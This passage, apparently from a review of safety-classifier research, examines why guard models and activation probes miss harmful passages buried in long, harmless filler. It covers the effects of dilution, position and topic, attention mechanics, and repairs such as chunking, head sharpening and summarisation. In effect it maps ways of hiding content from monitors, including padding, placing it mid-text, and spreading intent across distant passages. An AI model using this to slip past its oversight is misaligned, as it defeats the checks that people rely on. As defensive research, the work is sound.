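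A model may therefore miss a threat because its attention is spread too thinly or, separately, because of the text's length alone. If attention is spread too thinly, sharpening it should help even when the letter stays the same length. If the threat is too far from the point where the model gives its verdict, sharpening may do little, but moving the threat closer should help. Reciting the evidence shortens the text and so addresses both problems, which means its success can't show which one caused the miss. Both may also operate at once, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that recall fell somewhat even in long texts without harmless filler.

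### Attention weights and human attention

A language model processes every token of the threat, and does the same amount of work whether the resulting attention weights are large or small. A weight of 0.001 describes how much one head takes from one token at one step. This differs from human inattention, as when a radiologist looks past a tumour, because a person who isn't attending to a sentence may take in almost none of it.

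A model also computes attention separately in each of its heads, so it has no single focus. BlockSearch has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so it computes 448 sets of weights for every token, and these often differ. In many of its heads, much of the weight goes to the first token of each document, which is the same word every time and carries no information about the answer. Low attention to a passage can therefore be measured in particular heads, but it doesn't imply that the model was hurried, bored or focused on something else.

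## Safety classifiers tested on unsafe passages inside harmless text

In October 2025, Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked three small language models, all released in 2024, to pick abusive sentences out of long lists. Most tests of attention in long texts require a model to find a number, a document or the facts needed for a calculation. Detecting harm differs because the model isn't told in advance what the harmful sentence will be about.

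### Abusive sentences in a numbered list

The sentences came from three collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Each prompt defined one kind of abuse, gave a short example and ended with a numbered list of randomly chosen sentences. The model had to reply with the numbers of the abusive ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences averaging about 30 tokens each. Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the share of abusive sentences from 5% to 50%, where they appeared in the list, and whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. They ran each setting 128 times with new sentences.

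A list of unrelated sentences is less natural than the neighbour's letter, but it has no story or topic that could change how a sentence reads. Any change in performance must therefore come from the list's length and make-up.

The models found a larger percentage of the abusive sentences when those sentences made up more of the list. But at 6,000 tokens, a 50% share means about 100 abusive sentences and a 5% share only about 10, so their number changed along with their share. In the dilution experiment, which kept the number fixed and added only harmless sentences, recall fell in all three models. Precision also fell, but this is weaker evidence because precision drops whenever harmless sentences become more common.

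In lists of 1,500 tokens where a quarter of the sentences were abusive, the models generally did best when the abuse was in the first third of the list and worst when it was in the last. Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better with abuse in the middle third on two of the collections.

The models have more trouble with implicit abuse than with explicit abuse even without filler. Given one sentence at a time, Qwen-2.5 caught 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of the implicit ones. A classifier could therefore miss the tyre sentence, which is implicit, even without the text about bin collections.

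### Knowing how much without knowing which

The models were better at estimating how much of a list was abusive than at identifying the abusive sentences. When Llama-3 saw the hate speech collection one sentence at a time, it flagged 71% of the sentences, although only 38% were hate speech. When it saw the sentences in lists, the percentage it flagged followed the true percentage much more closely. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how many are abusive, but doesn't give it enough information to tell which ones.

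A model can count the abusive sentences in a list correctly and still misidentify many of them. Suppose 25 of 100 sentences are abusive, and the model flags 25 sentences, of which 13 are abusive. The total is correct, but the model has missed 12 abusive sentences and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones. Whenever the total is correct, the number of misses equals the number of false alarms. Schwark and colleagues think people aim for this balance when they search for rare targets.

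Some of the lost recall probably comes from the model flagging fewer sentences of any kind. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's figures imply that Llama-3 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences in the hate speech collection when given them one at a time. In a list that is 5% abusive, a model that flags about 5% of the sentences can wrongly flag little more than 5% of the harmless ones. Such a large drop in false alarms would normally come with more misses.

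The results at the other end of the range fit this explanation. As the abusive share rose from 25% to 50%, the models found more of the abuse but became worse at recognising harmless sentences. They seem to have become readier to flag sentences as abusive as abuse became more common, much as people do when targets are common. This would be a low-prevalence effect within a single text. Comparing lists with single sentences is less clean than comparing lists with each other, because the task also changed from answering yes or no to writing out a series of numbers.

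### Classifiers tested on texts of up to 32,768 words

Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral are general-purpose models, but a company would more likely use a classifier trained for safety. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of 15 such classifiers on much longer texts. They took safe and unsafe passages from 17 public collections of prompts and responses and surrounded them with the filtered Wikipedia text. The texts had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at one of five positions. Each classifier had to give one verdict on each of the 30,400 texts.

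The total of 15 includes two Qwen models twice. These models can label a text "controversial", which Chen and colleagues treated as unsafe in a strict version and safe in a loose one. The table gives results for eight of the classifiers and the average for all 15, as percentages.

| | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe texts passed, 256 words | Safe texts passed, 32,768 words |
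|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 77.2 | 23.6 | 14.6 | 89.3 | 98.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |
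| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 43.8 | 23.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 |

Unsafe recall fell by 50 points on average. At 4,096 words, a little longer than the neighbour's letter, the average classifier already missed more than half of the unsafe passages. Performance on safe texts hardly changed, with a difference of 1.3 points. (The paper's text calls this a fall, but the figures in its table add up to a rise.)

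That small average combines two opposite trends. Eleven of the 15 classifiers passed more of the safe texts at 32,768 words than at 256, by an average of about 8 points. The other four, which most often gave answers in an unusable format, passed fewer. Chen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so they became false alarms on safe texts and misses on unsafe ones.

At the longest length, WildGuard correctly flagged only two of 2,200 unsafe texts, but the published figures imply that at least 820 of its misses were unreadable answers rather than "safe" labels. A company can treat an unreadable answer as a reason to check the text again. ShieldGemma's failure is harder to spot because it labelled every text safe at 16,384 words and above.

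### Why gpt-oss-safeguard held up better

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that classifies text according to a policy its user writes, lost only 15 points. Reasoning alone doesn't explain this, because GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning also write out reasons for their verdicts, and they lost 44 and 63 points. PolyGuard gives only labels, yet it still caught 87% of unsafe passages at 4,096 words. With 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss-safeguard is also larger than the other classifiers, which have between 4 and 12 billion, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size, training and the written policy.

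Its advantage may also be smaller on other material. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report from the software company ServiceNow, compares classifiers on ordinary safety tests and on records of AI agents at work, which are up to 32,000 tokens long. gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 86% on the ordinary tests and 46% on the agent records, while Llama Guard 3 had 68% and 23%. The two sets differ in content as well as length, so these gaps don't measure the effect of length alone.

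Larger models have the same weakness. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that frontier models from 2026 miss more dangerous actions when they monitor very long transcripts of coding agents.

### Position and topic

Chen and colleagues found that classifiers caught more unsafe passages at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, the gap between the ends and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For responses, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and the beginning was the best position at every length. The results for numbered lists were somewhat different, with the end being the worst position. Those lists were far shorter, and the models had to find many sentences in them instead of judging the text as a whole.

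Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage reduced recall slightly less than random filler did. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.5 points, and 14 of the 15 classifiers showed the same tendency. In Connelly and colleagues' reading experiment, by contrast, only related distractors lowered people's comprehension.

Chen and colleagues explain the result as priming, in which a related topic keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. Another possible explanation is that text on a risky topic makes a classifier more likely to output "unsafe" whether or not it has detected the unsafe passage. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to check whether related filler also causes more false alarms on safe passages.

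Chen and colleagues also tested six of the classifiers with real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese text in place of the Wikipedia filler. Average recall still fell as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, by 41 points in conversations, 35 in code and 33 in Chinese.

### Dilution and length

When Chen and colleagues surrounded unsafe passages with Wikipedia text, average recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. In control texts, which they filled with copies of the unsafe passage to rule out dilution, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. The loss was 51 points with Wikipedia filler and 18 points in the controls, which is strong evidence that diluting an unsafe passage with harmless text lowers recall.

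The repeated version is weaker evidence about the size of the length effect, because the copies give a classifier extra chances to detect the passage. A 100-word passage fits into a text of 32,768 words more than 300 times, and recall was 9 points higher in the repeated version even at 256 words. The true length effect could be larger than 18 points, or smaller, because hundreds of identical paragraphs may impair detection in ways that ordinary long texts don't.

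Prompts that are naturally long and harmful throughout are a better test. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests a different kind of classifier on such prompts. One part of kNNGuard compares a language model's internal state at the last token of a prompt with the states for 100 labelled examples, half of them acceptable and half not. It then rates the prompt's risk using the closest examples.

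Ronchetti measured the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher risk score than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The average for two small models from Alibaba and Google fell from 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000.

Dilution can't explain much of that fall. Ronchetti took 256-token pieces from the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts and judged them with a separate text-comparison model. Each piece scored between 0.81 and 0.88, so the signs of harm ran through the whole prompt.

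The main problem was that all 100 examples were short. A model's internal state at the last token drifts as a text gets longer, so the long prompts did not closely resemble any of the examples. Adding a second set of longer examples for these prompts raised the score from 0.55 to 0.72. Chen and colleagues note that developers also train ordinary safety classifiers almost entirely on short texts, though those classifiers work differently and may not fail for the same reason.

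### Less able to detect harm, or less ready to flag it

Signal detection theory can show whether a classifier has become worse at telling unsafe texts from safe ones or less likely to flag text of either kind. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a useful example because it gave no unreadable answers at 32,768 words. The table gives d' and c calculated from its results.

| | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
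| Unsafe recall (the hit rate) | 66.14% | 14.50% |
| False alarm rate | 7.88% | 1.75% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.42 | −1.06 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.41 | −2.11 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.50 | 1.58 |

Llama Guard 3 became less able to separate unsafe texts from safe ones (d' fell) and less likely to flag either kind (c rose). The rise in c lowered recall more. Recall would have fallen from 66% to 25% if c had risen to 1.58 while d' stayed at 1.83, but only to 51% if d' had fallen and c had not changed.

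Llama Guard 3 applies the same rule at every length, so the rise in c must come from a change in the scores it gives. A rise in c usually suggests instead that an observer has adopted a stricter standard, as radiologists seem to when cancer is rare. Long filler moved the safe texts about 0.7 standard deviations further below the threshold and lowered the unsafe texts by about 1.5. Roughly half of the shift in the unsafe texts was therefore a general drift towards "safe", and the other half was a loss of the difference between the two groups.

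Dilution could also cause the general drift. Some of the safe passages come from collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and filler lowers the proportion of alarming words in those texts too. A classifier that responded only to this proportion would give lower scores to both safe and unsafe passages, and its c would rise.

The calculation assumes that the scores for safe and unsafe texts follow bell curves with the same spread, and that filler doesn't change that spread. It also pools prompts and responses, many kinds of harm and all five positions. Different assumptions would change the exact values and could change how the loss divides between d' and c. The direction of the drift is more certain, because Llama Guard 3's hit rate and false alarm rate both fell.

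### Harmless documents push verdicts towards "safe"

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found the same drift at much shorter lengths. They studied systems that look up documents and add them to a user's question before a model answers it. They added five harmless Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the classifiers' verdicts with and without the extracts. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family prompted to act as classifiers.

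The extracts changed the verdict on about 11% of the harmful requests on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts changing. On 1,569 harmless requests that sound risky, the extracts changed about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. Most changes on both kinds of request were therefore from "unsafe" to "safe".

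She and her colleagues offer two possible reasons. The classifiers may have learned to associate encyclopaedic writing with safe content, or the extra complexity may leave them uncertain, and they may default to "safe". Neither explanation depends on the harmful request becoming a smaller part of the text. Asking the larger gpt-oss model to reason at greater length lowered the share of changed verdicts by only about half a percentage point.

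They also found that a single extract changed nearly as many verdicts as ten did, and concluded that the amount of text is unlikely to be the main cause. This does not necessarily contradict the dilution account, because changed verdicts include corrections as well as new mistakes, and for two of the classifiers the share of new mistakes rose as the text grew. With one extract, new misses made up 50% of Llama Guard 3's changes and 55% of Llama Guard 4's, so misses and corrections nearly cancelled out. With ten extracts, new misses made up 75% and 95%.

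These two classifiers missed more unsafe passages as She and colleagues added text, which is more consistent with dilution than their conclusion suggests. The number of extracts had little effect on the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from the smaller of them, so its relative steadiness in the longer test may come partly from that model.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six of the classifiers to see how filler makes them miss unsafe passages. A classifier computes its verdict at the last token of its input, so they measured how much of that token's attention went to the unsafe passage, averaged over all heads and layers. They also computed the margin at that token, which is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". A classifier flags the text if the margin is above zero.

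As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the classifier, and the filler's share of attention rose. Average margins shrank in all six classifiers, and in several, many margins went from positive to negative. When the text consisted of copies of the passage, attention to the unsafe words rose slightly and the margins did not consistently fall. Much of the 18-point loss in the repeated texts may therefore come from classifiers other than these six, including those that fail completely on long inputs.

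Attention, margin and recall were also correlated across the 48 combinations of classifier and length. After Chen and colleagues controlled for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. They caution that this doesn't prove one causes the next. For example, some classifiers may be better than others in all three respects.

Attention to the unsafe passage fell much less than the texts grew. The texts became 128 times as long, so a classifier that spread its attention evenly would have given the passage 1/128 as much. Even in the example calculated from the softmax formula, where a single token has a fixed advantage of 8, attention fell 11-fold over the same range. These classifiers evidently still pick out the unsafe passage to some extent in very long texts.

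In each classifier, the 5% of attention heads most responsive to the unsafe passage supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. Most of the heads that consistently favoured the passage over the filler were in the middle and later layers. Chen and colleagues found that largely the same heads already favoured such passages in the general models from which the classifiers were trained, and that safety training had mainly strengthened these heads.

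### Hiding the filler and boosting attention

To test whether attention affects the verdict, Chen and colleagues changed what the classifiers could attend to in texts of 8,192 words or more. They first hid all the filler, leaving only the unsafe passage and the fixed instructions, and the six classifiers' average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage instead and left an equal amount of filler visible, the classifiers still labelled 24.0% of the texts unsafe.

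Keeping the harmful passage raised recall to 70.2%, while keeping the same amount of filler lowered it. Recall was still below the average of about 79% that the same six classifiers reached in the main test at 256 words. The classifiers also labeled 24.0% of texts unsafe when the only harmful passage was hidden, so the recall figures probably include some correct verdicts on long texts that had little to do with the passage.

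Chen and colleagues then left all the text visible and boosted the last token's attention to the passage, but only in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. They multiplied those attention weights by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled all the weights in each head to sum to one. For example, multiplying by 8 would raise a head's attention to the passage from 10% to 47%. The experimenters had to mark where the passage was, so this tested the mechanism but was not something a company could use.

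| Multiplier | Change in recall, selected heads |
|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points |
| 4 | +3.8 points |
| 8 | +6.4 points |

The same changes in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict, but even the strongest boost recovered only 6.4 points. Average attention to the passage had fallen by a factor of 5 at most, so multiplying it by 8 should have more than made up for the loss in a typical head. Reduced attention to the passage when the classifier decides therefore explains at most part of the drop in recall.

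The experiment may understate attention's role because it changed attention in only a few heads and only at the last token. Information about a threat can also reach the verdict indirectly, through later tokens whose attention the experiment did not change.

The boost also left the filler visible. If harmless prose makes a "safe" verdict more likely, as She and colleagues suggest, stronger attention to the threat would have to outweigh that effect, whereas hiding the filler removes it. That could explain why hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points and boosting attention raised it by only 6. Replacing the Wikipedia text with blank space, as Du and colleagues did in their arithmetic problems, would help show how much of the loss depends on the filler's content.

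## Repairing safety classifiers by splitting the text or sharpening attention

Filler makes safety classifiers miss harmful passages, so giving them less text at a time may help. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler, recall rose by 22 points, but this required knowing where each harmful passage was. They also tested two repairs that need neither this knowledge nor retraining. Chunked detection splits the text, and attention-head sharpening changes how a few attention heads distribute their weight.

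### Cutting the text into pieces

Chunked detection has three steps:

1. Cut the text into consecutive pieces of equal length. Chen and colleagues tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 words, without overlap.
2. Run the classifier on each piece as if it were the whole text.
3. Flag the whole text if the classifier flags any piece.

With 128-word pieces, the neighbour's 3,000-word letter becomes 24 pieces. The tyre sentence makes up 0.5% of the letter but about 12% of the piece that contains it.

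A cut may fall in the middle of the threat. For a fifteen-word sentence, this happens about 11% of the time with 128-word pieces and 22% with 64-word pieces. Overlapping pieces avoid the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a small open classifier, describes windows that each start halfway through the previous one, so any sentence shorter than half a window appears whole at least once. However, the classifier must process most of the text twice. In the report's example, a 10,000-token text takes about four passes with windows of 4,096 tokens. Even these windows would be much longer than HaloGuard's training inputs, which were at most 1,200 tokens long.

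### How false alarms add up

More pieces mean more chances to catch a threat, but also more chances to flag something harmless. If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless text of N pieces with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21% for the letter's 24 pieces, 47% for 64 pieces and 99% for 512. To keep that chance at 1% for a text of 64 pieces, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 6,400.

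The formula closely fits one detector's false alarm rate. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents DeFuse, which looks for instructions planted in documents for an AI agent to read. DeFuse scores 15-word windows, moving five words at a time, and uses the highest score as the score for the whole text. With a fixed threshold, it flagged 6% of harmless 20-word email extracts and 100% of 2,000-word ones. From 100 to 1,000 words, the false alarm rate rose almost exactly as it would if each window had an independent 2% chance of triggering a false alarm.

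DeFuse could still distinguish planted instructions from harmless text. At 2,000 words, a higher threshold would have caught 97% of the planted instructions with no false alarms among 500 harmless texts. The threshold should therefore rise with the number of windows. To flag at most a share α of harmless documents with N windows each, the detector should flag at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) of harmless windows. This works only if harmful windows score well above nearly all harmless ones, which is easier to achieve for planted instructions with distinctive wording than for harm in general.

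In LongGuard's tests, false alarms rose more slowly than the formula predicts. The table shows the average for six classifiers on safe texts cut into 64-word pieces.

| Length of text | Pieces | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 4 | 21.8% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 30.8% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 44.3% |
| 16,384 | 256 | 64.2% |
| 32,768 | 512 | 75.5% |

The false alarm rate starts high partly because each text contains a safe passage, and some of these sound dangerous. Between 4 and 16 pieces, it rises as if each extra piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm. Between 256 and 512 pieces, the implied chance per piece is only 0.15%. If it had stayed at 1%, the classifiers would have flagged nearly every safe text at the longest length.

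One explanation is that pieces of the same text resemble each other, so a classifier that passes one will probably pass the next. But the figures are also averages over six classifiers, some of which flag harmless text more readily than others. Averaging them would produce the same slowdown even if each classifier's errors were independent.

Larger pieces caused fewer false alarms even when the number of pieces stayed the same. With 64 pieces, the classifiers flagged 44% of safe texts when each piece had 64 words and 35% when each had 512. An alarming phrase has less context in a short piece and makes up a larger share of it.

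Other tests of splitting found the same trade-off. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on long documents such as research papers and email threads. Smaller pieces reduced misses but caused many more false alarms, and no detector achieved a good balance at any size. *AprielGuard* includes results for Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so it processed longer texts in overlapping pieces. On ordinary tests it caught 77% of attempts to manipulate an AI system, with a false alarm rate of 17%. On records of AI agents at work, it caught 75% but also flagged 71% of the harmless records, which made it of little use there. These records differed from the ordinary tests in content as well as length, so splitting may not explain the whole increase in false alarms.

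### Sharpening a few attention heads

Attention-head sharpening leaves the text whole. To choose the heads, Chen and colleagues divided each head's attention per token on the harmful passage by its attention per token on the filler. A ratio of 1 means the head gives both the same attention per token. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each of eight text lengths, averaged the ranks and kept the top 1%, 5% or 10%.

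In those heads, they divided every score by a temperature below 1 before applying softmax. In the earlier example, a token that scored 8 higher than all the others received a weight of 0.08 among 32,768 tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap becomes 16 and the token's weight rises to 0.996.

Sharpening favours whichever tokens already score highest, so nobody has to mark the harmful passage in advance. But it backfires in a head that scores the words about drains above the threat. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token or the fixed instructions, and sharpening would increase that weight. Chen and colleagues avoided these heads by choosing only those that consistently favoured harmful passages. Even so, sharpening 10% of heads at the lowest temperature, 0.1, made the classifiers less accurate on 256-word texts than no sharpening.

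### Choosing a setting by length

On average, splitting the text into 128-word pieces worked best for texts of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and 256-word pieces worked best for texts of 32,768 words. For texts of 256 words, it was better not to split.

Chen and colleagues therefore made a routing table for each classifier and each repair, with separate entries for eight lengths and for prompts and responses. They chose the entries using about 70% of the passages in their Wikipedia test and kept the rest for evaluation. Each entry is the setting with the highest F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The options included leaving the classifier unchanged.

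In use, the classifier first runs on the whole text. If it labels the text "unsafe", that label is final. Otherwise, it runs on the text again with the setting from the table. Splitting therefore can't overturn a correct detection, but neither repair can correct an "unsafe" label on a harmless text.

Across five test sets, chunking with one fixed setting raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2. The full routing system, which includes the table, raised it to 83.6, so a company could get most of the benefit by choosing one sensible chunk size.

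### What the repairs gained

Three of the five test sets use Wikipedia filler, including two made from chatbot responses. The other two contain long adversarial prompts. Chen and colleagues ran a separate test with three other kinds of filler. The table gives average scores for the same six classifiers.

| Test | Measure | No repair | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
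| Long adversarial prompts, set A | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Long adversarial prompts, set B | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long responses, set A | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long responses, set B | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Conversation as filler | F1 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
| Computer code as filler | F1 | 67.9 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Chinese text as filler | F1 | 57.4 | 74.1 | 67.9 |

Across the five main sets, chunking raised scores by about 22 points and sharpening by about 13. The sets of adversarial prompts contain no safe texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. But chunking raised scores just as much on average across the three sets that include safe texts.

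The gains varied widely between classifiers. Two Nemotron classifiers from Nvidia each gained 40 points from chunking, and Llama Guard 3 gained 26. PolyGuard and the strict version of Qwen3Guard already did fairly well and changed little. PolyGuard lost 0.1 points from chunking and gained 1.3 from sharpening, while Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 from chunking and 1.6 from sharpening. YuFeng-XGuard gained 23 points from chunking, but mostly because 88% of its original answers to one set of adversarial prompts were unusable. Splitting those prompts raised its recall on that set from 11% to 100%.

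False alarms on the main Wikipedia test rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. Judging by the published averages, recall rose from roughly 54% to 84% with chunking and to 71% with sharpening. Sensitivity (d') therefore rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 with chunking and to 1.3 with sharpening. Both repairs made the classifiers better at telling harmful texts from safe ones, but also more likely to flag either kind.

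The extra false alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 long texts, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, chunking would catch about 30 more of the harmful texts but wrongly flag about 1,200 more of the safe ones. In practice, it might add fewer false alarms than this, because many of the safe passages in the test sound dangerous. It might also add more, because the filler in the test had already passed a safety filter.

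F1 is a poor guide to how often splitting causes false alarms. On texts of 32,768 words, 64-word pieces had an F1 of 76.1 and 512-word pieces had 77.5, but the smaller pieces caused false alarms on 75% of safe texts and the larger ones on 35%. The F1 scores were close because the smaller pieces also caught more of the harmful passages, and more than half of the test texts were harmful. A company that sees little harmful text should probably choose the larger pieces.

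Chunking also takes more computation. Compared with a single check of the whole text, it processed 1.4 times as many tokens at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768, partly because each piece needs its own copy of the classifier's instructions. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many, but it requires access to the classifier's internals, whereas chunking works with any classifier that accepts text.

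Sharpening seems to have raised recall more than directly boosting attention to the harmful passage, which gained 6.4 points in Chen and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different lengths and settings. A likely reason for the difference is that sharpening acts at every token, not just the last one.

### What splitting the text loses

Splitting the text fails when distant parts are harmful only in combination. The neighbour complains about the blue car on page one and asks on page five when its owner will be away. Neither passage is harmful alone, and no 512-word piece contains both. Berlin and Swanda label whole conversations because a harmful purpose can build up over several messages, and a reply that looks harmless by itself may be harmful given the earlier messages.

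Splitting can also make harmless text look harmful. If the neighbour is only quoting a threat he received, a cut after the quotation leaves a piece with an apparent threat and no explanation. Overlapping windows help when the explanation is close by, but not when it is several pages away.

Chen and colleagues' experiments can't show how often either problem occurs. Their filler has no bearing on whether a passage is harmful, so removing it takes away no useful context, and splitting could do damage only by cutting through the passage itself. Their gains therefore apply to harm contained in one place. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents overlapping windows as a defence against requests spread across a long text as well, but a classifier that judges each window separately can catch such a request only if enough of it falls within one window.

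Classifiers that check a response while the main model is still writing it have a similar problem, because they can't see what comes next. According to *FreoStream* (2026), they often block sensitive but harmless content as a result. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks all the text so far at the end of each sentence and is trained on unfinished texts to keep its verdicts stable. Because it sees all the earlier text, it could connect page five with page one. But that text gets longer with every sentence, so dilution could return.

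### Summarising before judging

Summarising a text also shortens it without separating its parts. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a system that Anthropic developed to watch for misuse of models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. A complaint and a question that were pages apart could end up a few lines apart in the report.

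*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested this method with two Claude models as monitors of an AI agent. The method improved detection for both, and it helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the benefit may now be larger. However, the test used records of an agent's actions, not long documents containing a harmful passage.

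The first summary is the weak point, because a model summarising page one of the letter may leave out a blue car that seems unimportant on its own. The final judge then can't connect the car with the question on page five. HaloGuard's developers chose overlapping windows partly because a summary can drop details that matter for safety.

### Training classifiers on long text

Training a classifier on long texts could remove the need to split them. ServiceNow trained AprielGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It then tested the classifier on 282 documents and conversations of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, after inserting harmful material at different points in about half of them. *AprielGuard* reports a recall of 96% and a false alarm rate of 1%. When the classifier wrote out its reasoning first, recall fell to 78% and the false alarm rate fell to zero.

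These figures are far better than those for chunking, but the test was probably easier. AprielGuard's recall on ordinary public tests was only 89%, with 11% false alarms, and there is no obvious reason why harm should be easier to find in a longer text. ServiceNow created both the training data and the long test texts, so the two may share features that other documents lack.

The agent records allow a fairer comparison because several classifiers judged the same material. AprielGuard caught 91% of the attempts to manipulate an agent, with 1% false alarms, compared with 75% and 71% for Prompt Guard 2, which read the records in overlapping pieces. But Prompt Guard 2 has about 1% as many parameters, and ServiceNow had included agent records in AprielGuard's training. To find out how much the long training texts helped, ServiceNow would have to train a second copy of AprielGuard on short texts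 only and test both copies on the same harmful passages with increasing amounts of filler.

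## Google's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini

An activation probe reuses the internal states that the main model has already computed, but it has to combine up to a million of them into one decision. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues showed that the method of combining them greatly affects how many harmful requests a probe misses. They trained several probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks placed inside very long prompts. A probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99.1% of the requests, while one that looked for the most suspicious ten tokens in a row missed 3.0%.

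### Attack requests among a million tokens of code

The probes take their input from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained them on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. To make long test prompts, they had Gemini name public code repositories related to an attack request, then added code from those repositories until the prompt was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding questions, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

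A 50-token request makes up about 0.005% of such a prompt, compared with about 0.5% for the tyre threat in the neighbour's letter.

### Means, maximums and windows

A probe gives each token j a value vⱼ, which is higher if the internal state at that token looks more like those from attack requests. It then combines the values for all n tokens into one score. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

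- mean: (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n
- attention: [exp(a₁)v₁ + … + exp(aₙ)vₙ] ÷ [exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)], where aⱼ is a second learned score for how much token j should count
- maximum: the largest of v₁, v₂, …, vₙ
- rolling window: the largest result that the attention formula gives for any ten consecutive tokens

The attention formula is a softmax like the one inside a language model, but it is part of the probe. All the probes except the mean probe first pass each internal state through a small neural network. These probes also have several heads, each with its own values, and add up the heads' results.

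Suppose 50 harmful tokens in a row each have a value of +4, every filler token has a value of −1, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above zero. For the attention and rolling-window probes, suppose also that each harmful token's attention score is 3 higher than each filler token's.

| Tokens in the prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.25 | +3.35 | +4 | +4 |
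| 2,000 | −0.875 | +0.70 | +4 | +4 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.9998 | −0.995 | +4 | +4 |

The mean falls below zero once the prompt is longer than 250 tokens. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because in a million tokens the harmful request raises the mean by only 0.00025, and ordinary differences between codebases would be much larger. The attention probe works on longer prompts than the mean does, but to flag the request among a million tokens it would need an attention advantage of about 8.5 instead of 3.

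The maximum and rolling-window scores don't change as filler accumulates, provided that every filler token has a value of −1. In practice, a few will have high values by chance. If one token of harmless code has a value of +6 and its neighbours have −1, the maximum probe scores the prompt at +6. A window that weights its ten tokens equally scores it at (6 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.3, and the prompt passes. But the rolling-window probe also uses attention weights, so it only partly protects against such tokens. If the stray token's attention score is 3 higher than its neighbours', the window's score rises to +3.8.

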